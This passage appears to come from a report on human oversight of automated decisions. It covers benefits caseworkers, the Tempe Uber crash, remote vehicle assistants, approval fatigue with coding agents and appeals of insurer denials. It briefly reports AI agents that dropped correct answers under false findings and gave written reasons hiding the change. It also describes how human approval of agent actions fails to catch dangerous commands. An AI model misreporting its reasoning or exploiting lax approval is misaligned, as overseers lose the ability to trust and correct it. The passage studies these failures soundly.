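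A caseworker who receives only flagged files knows the model's output before she opens one. Mixing 50 unflagged claims with 350 flagged ones helps only a little, because she can still expect seven files in eight to be flagged. But the agency can hide the score and the reason for the flag, and first ask her a question that the flag does not answer, such as whether the income was a single payment.

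### When explanations help

An explanation helps a reviewer if it shows where to look for a mistake. Suppose the model flags the woman with £3,000 of back wages. The explanation "income pattern typical of overpaid claims" sounds reasonable, but the caseworker can't check it. If the explanation instead read "employer reported £3,000 more than declared in March" and linked to the March payslip, the caseworker could see within a minute that the money was back wages.

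The evidence on explanations is mixed. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was limited but easy to understand. The EDPS also cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can increase over-reliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who suggest that well-designed ones can reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and they had a reason to get the answer right. That fits the payslip example, because reading a link takes less effort than reconstructing the claim.

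In the meal experiment, the explanation could both help and mislead. It listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised and the carbohydrates saved by each suggested replacement. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and a careful reader could notice that this ingredient was missing from the list. But the precise carbohydrate figures did not reveal the omission, and they seemed to support replacing an ingredient that should have been kept.

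Reviewers may follow a faulty model even when its explanation reveals the fault. In the hiring and lending experiment, the discriminatory model showed a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that it gave men a better grade than women. They followed it as readily as they followed the fair model. Nobody had told them what to do when gender affected the grade, and in interviews they asked for more guidance on when to override.

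A generative AI system's explanation of its answer can also be wrong. Roy and colleagues had AI agents answer 20 questions about medical images, then gave them false findings. When an agent abandoned a correct answer, it almost never mentioned the conflict in its written reasons and often cited the image as support for its new answer. A reviewer who read only those reasons would not have known that the agent had changed its answer. The sample was small, and another AI model labelled the reasons.

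Many people recommend showing how confident the system is, including the EDPS and Dratsch, in the Radiological Society of North America's news item *ai bias may impair accuracy*. In the meal experiment, however, adding the AI's confidence to the explanation when the AI was uncertain did not work significantly better than the explanation alone. At the agency, a confidence score could do harm, because the simple model gave the woman with back wages a score of 0.99995. A notice that her £3,000 gap is outside the range in the training data would be more useful.

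General warnings are probably weak too. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, researchers used different messages to influence radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand, but the messages made no significant difference to their decisions. A banner warning that the model can make mistakes is therefore no substitute for showing reviewers the mistake or training them on real ones.

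### How long a case may take

Time pressure makes automation bias worse, because people who have accepted a computer's answer tend not to look for information that contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings on this problem in aviation. Time pressure can also make the job seem pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses.

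More time does not guarantee better review. In the experiment with emissions tables, time spent on the task had almost no direct correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between people, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. It matters more whether the reviewer has time for the step that would settle the case.

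The agency can provide that time without hiring anyone. With the higher threshold, its 100 hours allow an average of 15 minutes for each of 400 flags. Suppose a payslip settles 320 of the files in 10 minutes each, and the other 80 take 35 minutes each because they need a phone call to the employer. The total is still 100 hours. A strict 15-minute limit would force caseworkers to guess on those 80 files, while leaving them time to spare on the rest. The agency should therefore set an average for the team and no limit for any single file.

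### Targets, blame and paperwork

A reviewer who has the evidence and the time may still approve a wrong output because approving is easier or safer for her. Australia's Robodebt scheme, with its volume targets, is an extreme case, but smaller pressures can also shift decisions.

Effort is one of them. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures, so it missed more errors but also made fewer false corrections. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work made people more reluctant to reject figures, but it didn't make them clearly better or worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

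That reluctance would be costly for the agency even if accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a new form leads caseworkers to catch 12 fewer of the 120 mistaken flags and wrongly overturn 12 fewer of the 280 correct ones. They would make the same number of errors, but at the invented costs of £1,000 for a wrongful suspension and £400 for a lost overpayment, the agency would be £7,200 a month worse off.

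The form also makes overturning a flag slower than confirming one. Confirming takes one click, while overturning requires a written justification that takes ten minutes. If a team catches 60% of the mistaken flags and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct ones, it overturns 100 flags a month and spends nearly 17 of its 100 hours writing justifications. If the team's target is based only on the number of files reviewed, the easiest way to meet it is to overturn fewer flags. Beck and colleagues recommend separating the tasks, so that one group judges whether an output is right and another works out the correction.

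Fear of blame can have an even larger effect. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system in case its output later proves correct. Suppose auditors find every payment that a caseworker wrongly restores, but a wrongful suspension comes to light only if the claimant objects, which one in eight does. If she gets the same reprimand for either mistake, she is safer confirming a flag unless she is at least 89% sure that it is wrong. By the agency's own weighting of the two mistakes, she should overturn it if she thinks there is more than a 29% chance that it is wrong. Telling her to use her judgement will not fix this, because a wrongful restoration is eight times as likely to earn her a reprimand as a wrongful suspension.

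Making reviewers accountable can therefore help or harm. Dratsch suggests that automation bias may decrease if people feel accountable for their decisions. At the agency, this would work only if caseworkers were as accountable for confirming a flag as for overturning it. They should have to answer for not reading a file, but not for a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is a less promising remedy. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. A larger bonus that more people could win might do more, but no payment will help a reviewer who doesn't understand the rule that the output breaks.

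Finally, reviewers need permission to disagree with their employer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing the company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers is a small sample, but their attitude is unsurprising in employees. An agency that wants caseworkers to protect claimants has to state in writing that this is part of their job, and its managers must not discourage overrides, as some managers did in Polish job centres.

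### A specification for the benefits agency

The agency could set up its review as follows. The evidence supports some of these elements better than others, and the numbers depend on the invented prices.

1. Payments continue until a caseworker decides. If nobody has opened a file after two weeks, a supervisor gets an alert and the claimant still gets her money. Otherwise, a backlog would have the same effect as approving every flag.

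2. The first screen shows the claim, the payslips and the employer's record side by side, without the model's score or reasons. About one file in eight is an unflagged claim. The caseworker can then study the evidence before the model directs her attention to part of it.

3. She answers two or three factual questions, such as "Was this a single payment?" and "Does the payslip match the employer's record?" People often miss errors that depend on a rule, and a question makes her apply the rule to this claim. The system saves her answers so that the agency can see whether she later abandons a correct one.

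4. The second screen shows whether the model flagged the claim and, if so, which figure contributed most, with a link to the document behind it. It warns her if any number is outside the range of the training data. It does not show the score, which can be very high when the model is wrong, or display the flag in red, because the EDPS warns that even colours can push people towards hasty acceptance.

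5. A written rule tells her to suspend the payment only if she is more than about 70% sure that the claim is overpaid. This follows from the cost of each mistake, and it gives her the guidance that the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment lacked. Since 30% of the 400 flags are mistaken, a file that tells her nothing new should normally end with the payment continuing.

6. She can choose "suspend", "continue" or "get more evidence". The buttons are the same size, none is preselected, and both final decisions require one reason from a short list. If her decision contradicts her earlier answers, the screen asks her to resolve the conflict. Confirming a flag then takes as much effort as overturning it, and she is less likely to identify back wages correctly and suspend the claim anyway.

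7. A separate team calculates any corrected payment, so a caseworker doesn't create extra work for herself by finding a mistake.

8. The team plans for an average of 15 minutes per file, with no limit on a single file. Time spent waiting for an employer to reply does not count. This leaves room for the phone calls that settle the hardest cases.

9. Her decision takes effect without a manager's approval. Supervisors check equal shares of suspended and continued claims, and her appraisal ignores how many flags she overturns. If only overrides needed approval or attracted checks, she would have a reason to avoid them.

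10. She can't correct the model herself, so a button lets her report recurring faults to the analyst, who must reply.

The case for hiding the model's reasons at first is the weakest, given the result with heart sounds. The agency could try the two-screen version with half its caseworkers and show the other half everything at once. If the two-screen group catches no more mistakes than the other group after a few months, the agency should drop the extra screen and use the time for phone calls.

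## Supervising systems that act in real time

Someone supervising a moving car has to reach a correct judgement in time to act on it. She can't set the case aside to gather information, as a caseworker can set aside a claimant's file while telephoning an employer. She also has to notice the problem herself, whereas the agency's model flags cases for the caseworker. A vehicle supervisor may watch for weeks without needing to intervene, then have two seconds to act.

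### Attention, awareness and seconds

Bainbridge's 1983 paper drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Reliable systems make this worse. In its accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A supervisor whose system goes wrong once a year has almost no reminders to look, while one whose system goes wrong ten times a day has them constantly.

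A supervisor may also lose situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. A person who is steering gains this awareness as she drives, because she has just slowed for the bend and seen the cyclist. A supervisor who looks up from something else has to work out what is happening before she can choose between braking and swerving.

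A car keeps moving while its operator takes over from the automated driving system. The NTSB report contains one measured takeover, from a test car in Arizona in 2018. An alert told the operator that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, a car travels 59 metres in that time. Braking as hard as that car could on that road adds about 21 metres, for a total stopping distance of about 80 metres. This is one response by one operator, so it can't serve as a benchmark, and operators may take longer to recognise a hazard that comes without an alert.

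### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when something unusual happens. Handling these unusual events well was the hardest part of the old job, and it takes practice that operators used to get from the routine work that is now automated. The first generation of supervisors can rely on skills they learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors never had those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Researchers have since measured some loss of skill in clinicians who use AI.

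Automation can improve overall safety even if it leaves the supervisor out of practice. Suppose a driver meets 100 hazards a year and mishandles one, causing an accident. If an automated system handles 98 of them and the supervisor mishandles half of the other two, there is still one accident a year. If the system handles 99, the expected number falls to half an accident, even though the supervisor is no better. But an organisation will badly underestimate the risk if it assumes she will handle the remaining hazards as well as the driver did.

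### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | | Looks down towards her phone |
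| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | 45 | Classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Predicts a collision; withholds braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
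| 1 | 43 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the classification, so it kept treating the pedestrian as something that had just appeared. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

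The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The distances suggest that the operator had time to prevent the crash, but not much. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact when it came out of a bend and the pedestrian entered a driver's normal field of view. An operator who braked fully within 2.7 seconds could have stopped in time. The NTSB allows only 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracts the whole braking time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. If the operator had needed three seconds, as she did after the earlier alert, the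 car would have hit the pedestrian at about 24 mph instead of 39.

Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake. Uber switched these off in autonomous mode because their radar and that of its own system could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that the standard car would avoid the dummy or slow down substantially. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. It said that a new tablet had made logging events simpler and that the change let it run more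 cars.

Each Uber car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. This operator had received an award for her performance in late 2017, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

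Uber suspended the operator and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation two months later. Arizona stopped the company's tests in the state, but Uber was testing in Pittsburgh again by the end of the year. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

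### The moral crumple zone and the 737 MAX

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of such operators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what it did, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

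The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. The operator couldn't change how the software classified pedestrians or restore the emergency brake, but she could have put her phone away. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber knew that some operators used their phones, yet it still relied mainly on one operator's attention to prevent a fatal collision. Elish's idea explains the punishment better than the crash, since only the operator was convicted.

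The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, had much less control. A system called MCAS automatically adjusted the aircraft's tail stabiliser and could push the nose down unexpectedly. Boeing had left it out of the flight manual, so the first crew did not know it existed. The EDPS reports that limited transparency and inadequate training made it hard for pilots to override MCAS in an emergency.

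The EDPS also describes the accidents as overreliance on automation, which seems a poor description because the crews were fighting the automation. Arguably, the design relied too much on the pilots. A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, while one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. Inattentive operators need a reason to watch, but these pilots were already watching and needed to know about MCAS and to have a design that gave them time to respond.

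### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Operators of driverless taxis and trucks employ assistants in remote centres. When a vehicle encounters something it can't resolve, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request and an assistant responds. Assistants don't watch one vehicle continuously.

In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their remote assistants work with self-driving vehicles. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, assistants generally give guidance, approvals or clarifications and don't control the steering, brakes or accelerator. At May Mobility, for example, they can suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the vehicle proposes, and the onboard system can still reject it. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo told the senator that some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward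 at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles for each assistant. How busy the assistants are depends on how often the vehicles request help. An assistant would get a request every 84 seconds if each vehicle sent one an hour, but fewer than two an hour if each sent one a day. All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, so nobody outside the companies can tell how heavy the workload is.

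Senator Markey's office puts more emphasis on delays in the connection. The companies that answered reported average one-way delays of between 100 and 300 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters a great deal if someone is steering remotely. If a remote assistant is only advising a car that drives itself, the time the assistant needs to understand the scene probably matters more. Markey also asked how long a vehicle waits after requesting help before a person begins to respond. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure but said that a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

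The companies also assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Remote assistance therefore needs checks on the assistant's advice as well as on the car's decisions.

As of March 2026, the US had no federal standards for the remote assistants who help autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate. An industry consortium published a voluntary best practice in 2023 that limits assistants to giving information and advice and includes guidance on training. Companies otherwise set their own standards. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving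 licence, while Aurora requires a US one.

State rules can also be weak. A 2018 Arizona order required companies testing self-driving cars with no one inside to declare that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if their driving systems failed. The NTSB found in 2019 that the state's transport department had no process for verifying these declarations.

### Approving an agent's actions

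Supervisors of AI agents often develop approval fatigue, the opposite of the problem vehicle operators have. A coding agent may ask permission before each command it runs or file it changes, and nearly all of these actions are harmless. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time. Each uneventful approval makes reading the next request seem less worthwhile.

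Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, but the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

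Anthropic used these data to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session, not the same people as they tired. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and they would have to be very unrepresentative for manual approval to be a reliable safeguard.

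Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage builds up over time. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while following a long stream of plans and actions and judging the risk of each step. As she hands over more of the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes less able to recognise a bad step, an effect they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's argument applied to software. They add that a feedback loop could develop if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, because tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder.

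Their paper answers several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search user judges a document, while an agent's user authorises actions that are already part of a plan in progress. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that using them takes attention, which people run out of. They also dispute the claim that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences can't produce them if users prefer fluent answers that discourage scrutiny.

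The evidence in this position paper is uneven. There is good evidence that people miss errors in routine approvals. The claim that supervising agents erodes skill relies more on studies of other kinds of AI use and on users' own accounts. The feedback loop is a hypothesis.

Asking for approval at better-chosen points is sensible even if the long-term claims turn out to be wrong. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections were probably about preferences, not danger, but they show that people engage when the question is worth considering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action and recommends approval points based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

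Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to process its 400 flagged claims each month, and the agent takes ten steps per claim, such as opening records, requesting a payslip and drafting a letter. If caseworkers have to approve every step, their 100 hours allow 90 seconds for each of the 4,000 requests. If they approve only suspensions, they have 15 minutes for each of the 400 decisions that can leave someone unable to pay rent. The agent can request a payslip without approval because an unnecessary request does little harm.

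The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves time, but reliability also leads supervisors to stop checking. An agency that relaxes approvals should therefore limit what the agent can do by itself, so that a rare failure does less damage.

### Design choices

The most important choice is what the system does when nobody responds. US federal rules require a fail-safe for high-impact AI where practicable. This can't always be a simple stop, because a truck that halts in a live traffic lane isn't in a safe state. An agent that halts halfway through a batch may leave some claimants' records changed and others not, so each step should be reversible or the agent should apply the whole batch at once after approval. The system also has to be able to reach a safe state without help, because the supervisor may not be there to give it.

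An alert should come early enough for a person to use it. In Volvo's simulation, its collision warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, or about 49 metres away at 44 mph, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's. Earlier alerts usually mean more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. But after the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when it could only soften an impact, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph.

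Uber also installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. In the nearly three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds, so such a camera could have alerted her several times. The camera can't detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. For software agents, they suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

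Long shifts probably make lapses more likely, and companies' rules on shifts differ widely. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving and later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks and a system for reporting fatigue without penalty. At May Mobility, assistants report before every shift, in a questionnaire, whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. A shorter shift would not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, since the operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Rotating people between watching and doing the task themselves deals with boredom as well as tiredness, and gives them some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation removes. Uber also returned to two operators per car, which adds a second observer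 and lets the driver concentrate on the road.

Finally, the organisation can limit where and how the system runs. The EDPS warns that a system might not hand over control when it meets conditions it can't manage. It says designers should build in the system's limits, because it isn't enough for operators to know them. Uber's software would not start outside mapped routes, but the operator had to keep the car out of heavy rain and snow. When the company resumed testing, it limited tests to a one-mile loop and 25 mph. At that speed, a car whose operator takes three seconds to react needs about 40 metres to stop, half the distance it needs at 44 mph. The benefits agency could similarly give its agent access to a drafts folder but not to the payment system, so that the agent can't suspend anyone's benefits while a caseworker isn't paying attention.

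## Reviewing a decision after the affected person objects

A person who reviews an objection usually has days or weeks rather than seconds, but the decision has often already taken effect. She also has the affected person's account, which earlier reviewers lacked. The woman with £3,000 of back wages knows why her income rose in March. A caseworker could have learned this from the employer, but only if she had seen a reason in the file to ask. Other facts, such as a claimant's illness or a flatmate with the same surname, may not be in any record.

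*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), describes an insurer that refused to pay $668 for a cancer patient's radiation therapy. The insurer refused because its system found no prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. After the clinic sent a screenshot of the approval, the insurer reversed its decision and corrected the system, which had misread the dates the approval covered.

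A review that depends on an appeal misses people who don't pursue one. Some notice a smaller payment, assume the rules have changed, and never learn that there was a decision to contest. Others get a letter but are too ill to answer it, can't obtain the documents they need, or give up after a first refusal.

### 920 errors out of 1,000

Suppose the benefits agency has wrongly suspended 1,000 claimants. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 80 errors and 920 remain. Fairer hearings would help only a little, since 900 errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded. Doubling the share who appeal, at the same success rate, would leave 840.

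The agency corrects more errors if it uses successful appeals to find other cases with the same cause. The model's mishandling of back wages causes about 400 of the 1,000 mistaken suspensions. If a few successful appeals lead the analyst to reopen and correct all of these, and the other 600 people appeal and win at the original rates, 552 errors remain.

### Denials by the batch at Cigna

ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A later ProPublica report, republished by the physicians' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards that allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation. At that pace, 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours.

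PxDx, the system behind these refusals, is much simpler than a trained model. It compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure. According to former employees, it sent the mismatches to doctors, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna told ProPublica that this description was incorrect and that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said it reviews these claims after treatment, so a refusal does not stop anyone getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

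An internal presentation from 2014 suggests why nobody would want to open the files. Cigna expected that adding one nerve test to the list would produce over 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. The plan therefore saved money only if the doctors did not review claims properly. Having few appeals would also help keep costs down, and another Cigna document estimated that 5% of patients would appeal.

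Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let the case continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their bills. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna broke the law. In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

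### What is alleged about nH Predict, and what courts have decided

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns a system built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. The system compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care she should need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

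The plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on the prediction to end such care, that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealthcare calls the allegations unfounded and says medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

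No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the state-law claims but kept two about the insurer's contractual promises. He also waived the usual requirement that patients complete the official appeals process before suing (DLA Piper, *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed*, 2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused the plaintiffs' requests for documents on the system's financial benefits and on staff incentives (National Law Review, *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims*, 2026).

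The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit and is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If that share and the alleged appeal rate of 0.2% are both right, two of every 1,000 denials were appealed and fewer than two were reversed. Those appeals provide almost no evidence about whether the other 998 denials were correct.

### What a reversal rate measures

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for those over 65. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, found that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that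 were appealed.

The inspector general has since published figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The table draws on HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and on KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
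|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The success rate on appeal varies from 36% to 95%, but in every row insurers reversed fewer than one refusal in five. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9% of all refusals in 2024 were wrong. The true share could be nearly 100%, because nobody re-examined the refusals that patients accepted.

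Even the 9% may be too high as a minimum. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both to refuse the request and to approve it later. An insurer may also give in to avoid the next stage, where an independent body hears the case and a loss can lower the plan's public star rating. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals, and this incentive might help explain why.

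Finding the error rate requires a random sample of all refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general used this method for the 2022 report. Coding experts, and doctors where needed, examined 247 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved (95% confidence interval 9% to 19%). According to KFF, more than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019, about six times the estimated error rate.

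Selection in who appeals can produce a gap of this size. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly refused patient appeals, and *b* the chance that a rightly refused patient does. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share that succeed is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*). With *e* at 13.3%, that share is 80% when wrongly refused patients are about 26 times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones. Real patients are probably worse than that at telling whether their refusal was wrong, and documents submitted late would account for some of the gap.

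The random sample also contains the best evidence on how well appeals work. Insurers had reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed, though there were few of these. But most people who were wrongly refused never had an appeal heard, and insurers had reversed only about a fifth of all the wrong refusals within three months.

After ProPublica's report, a member of Congress told Cigna that if Medicare Advantage's reversal rate of about 80% was at all illustrative, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. The Medicare rate may not apply to PxDx, because it concerns requests made before treatment and includes only patients who appealed. The inspector general's summary does not attribute naviHealth's refusals to software, so the company's 97% reversal rate on nursing-facility appeals does not measure nH Predict's performance. A rate that high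 is still a good reason for a regulator to examine a random sample of files.

### Requiring a clinician to refuse

Some governments have responded by requiring that a clinician make any decision to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The federal government's WISeR pilot began using AI in January 2026 for prior authorisation of selected traditional Medicare services in six states. The Medicare agency has promised that licensed clinicians will make the final decision to refuse.

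These rules forbid fully automatic refusals but would do little about the conduct ProPublica described, in which licensed doctors signed every letter. Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. Maryland's regulator said that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. A useful rule would require the clinician to examine the patient's record and would let a regulator check how long the clinician spent on it.

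Clinicians who do consider a case can also be wrong. One medical director in the inspector general's sample refused a scan for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare's rules don't require.

### What a fair appeal needs

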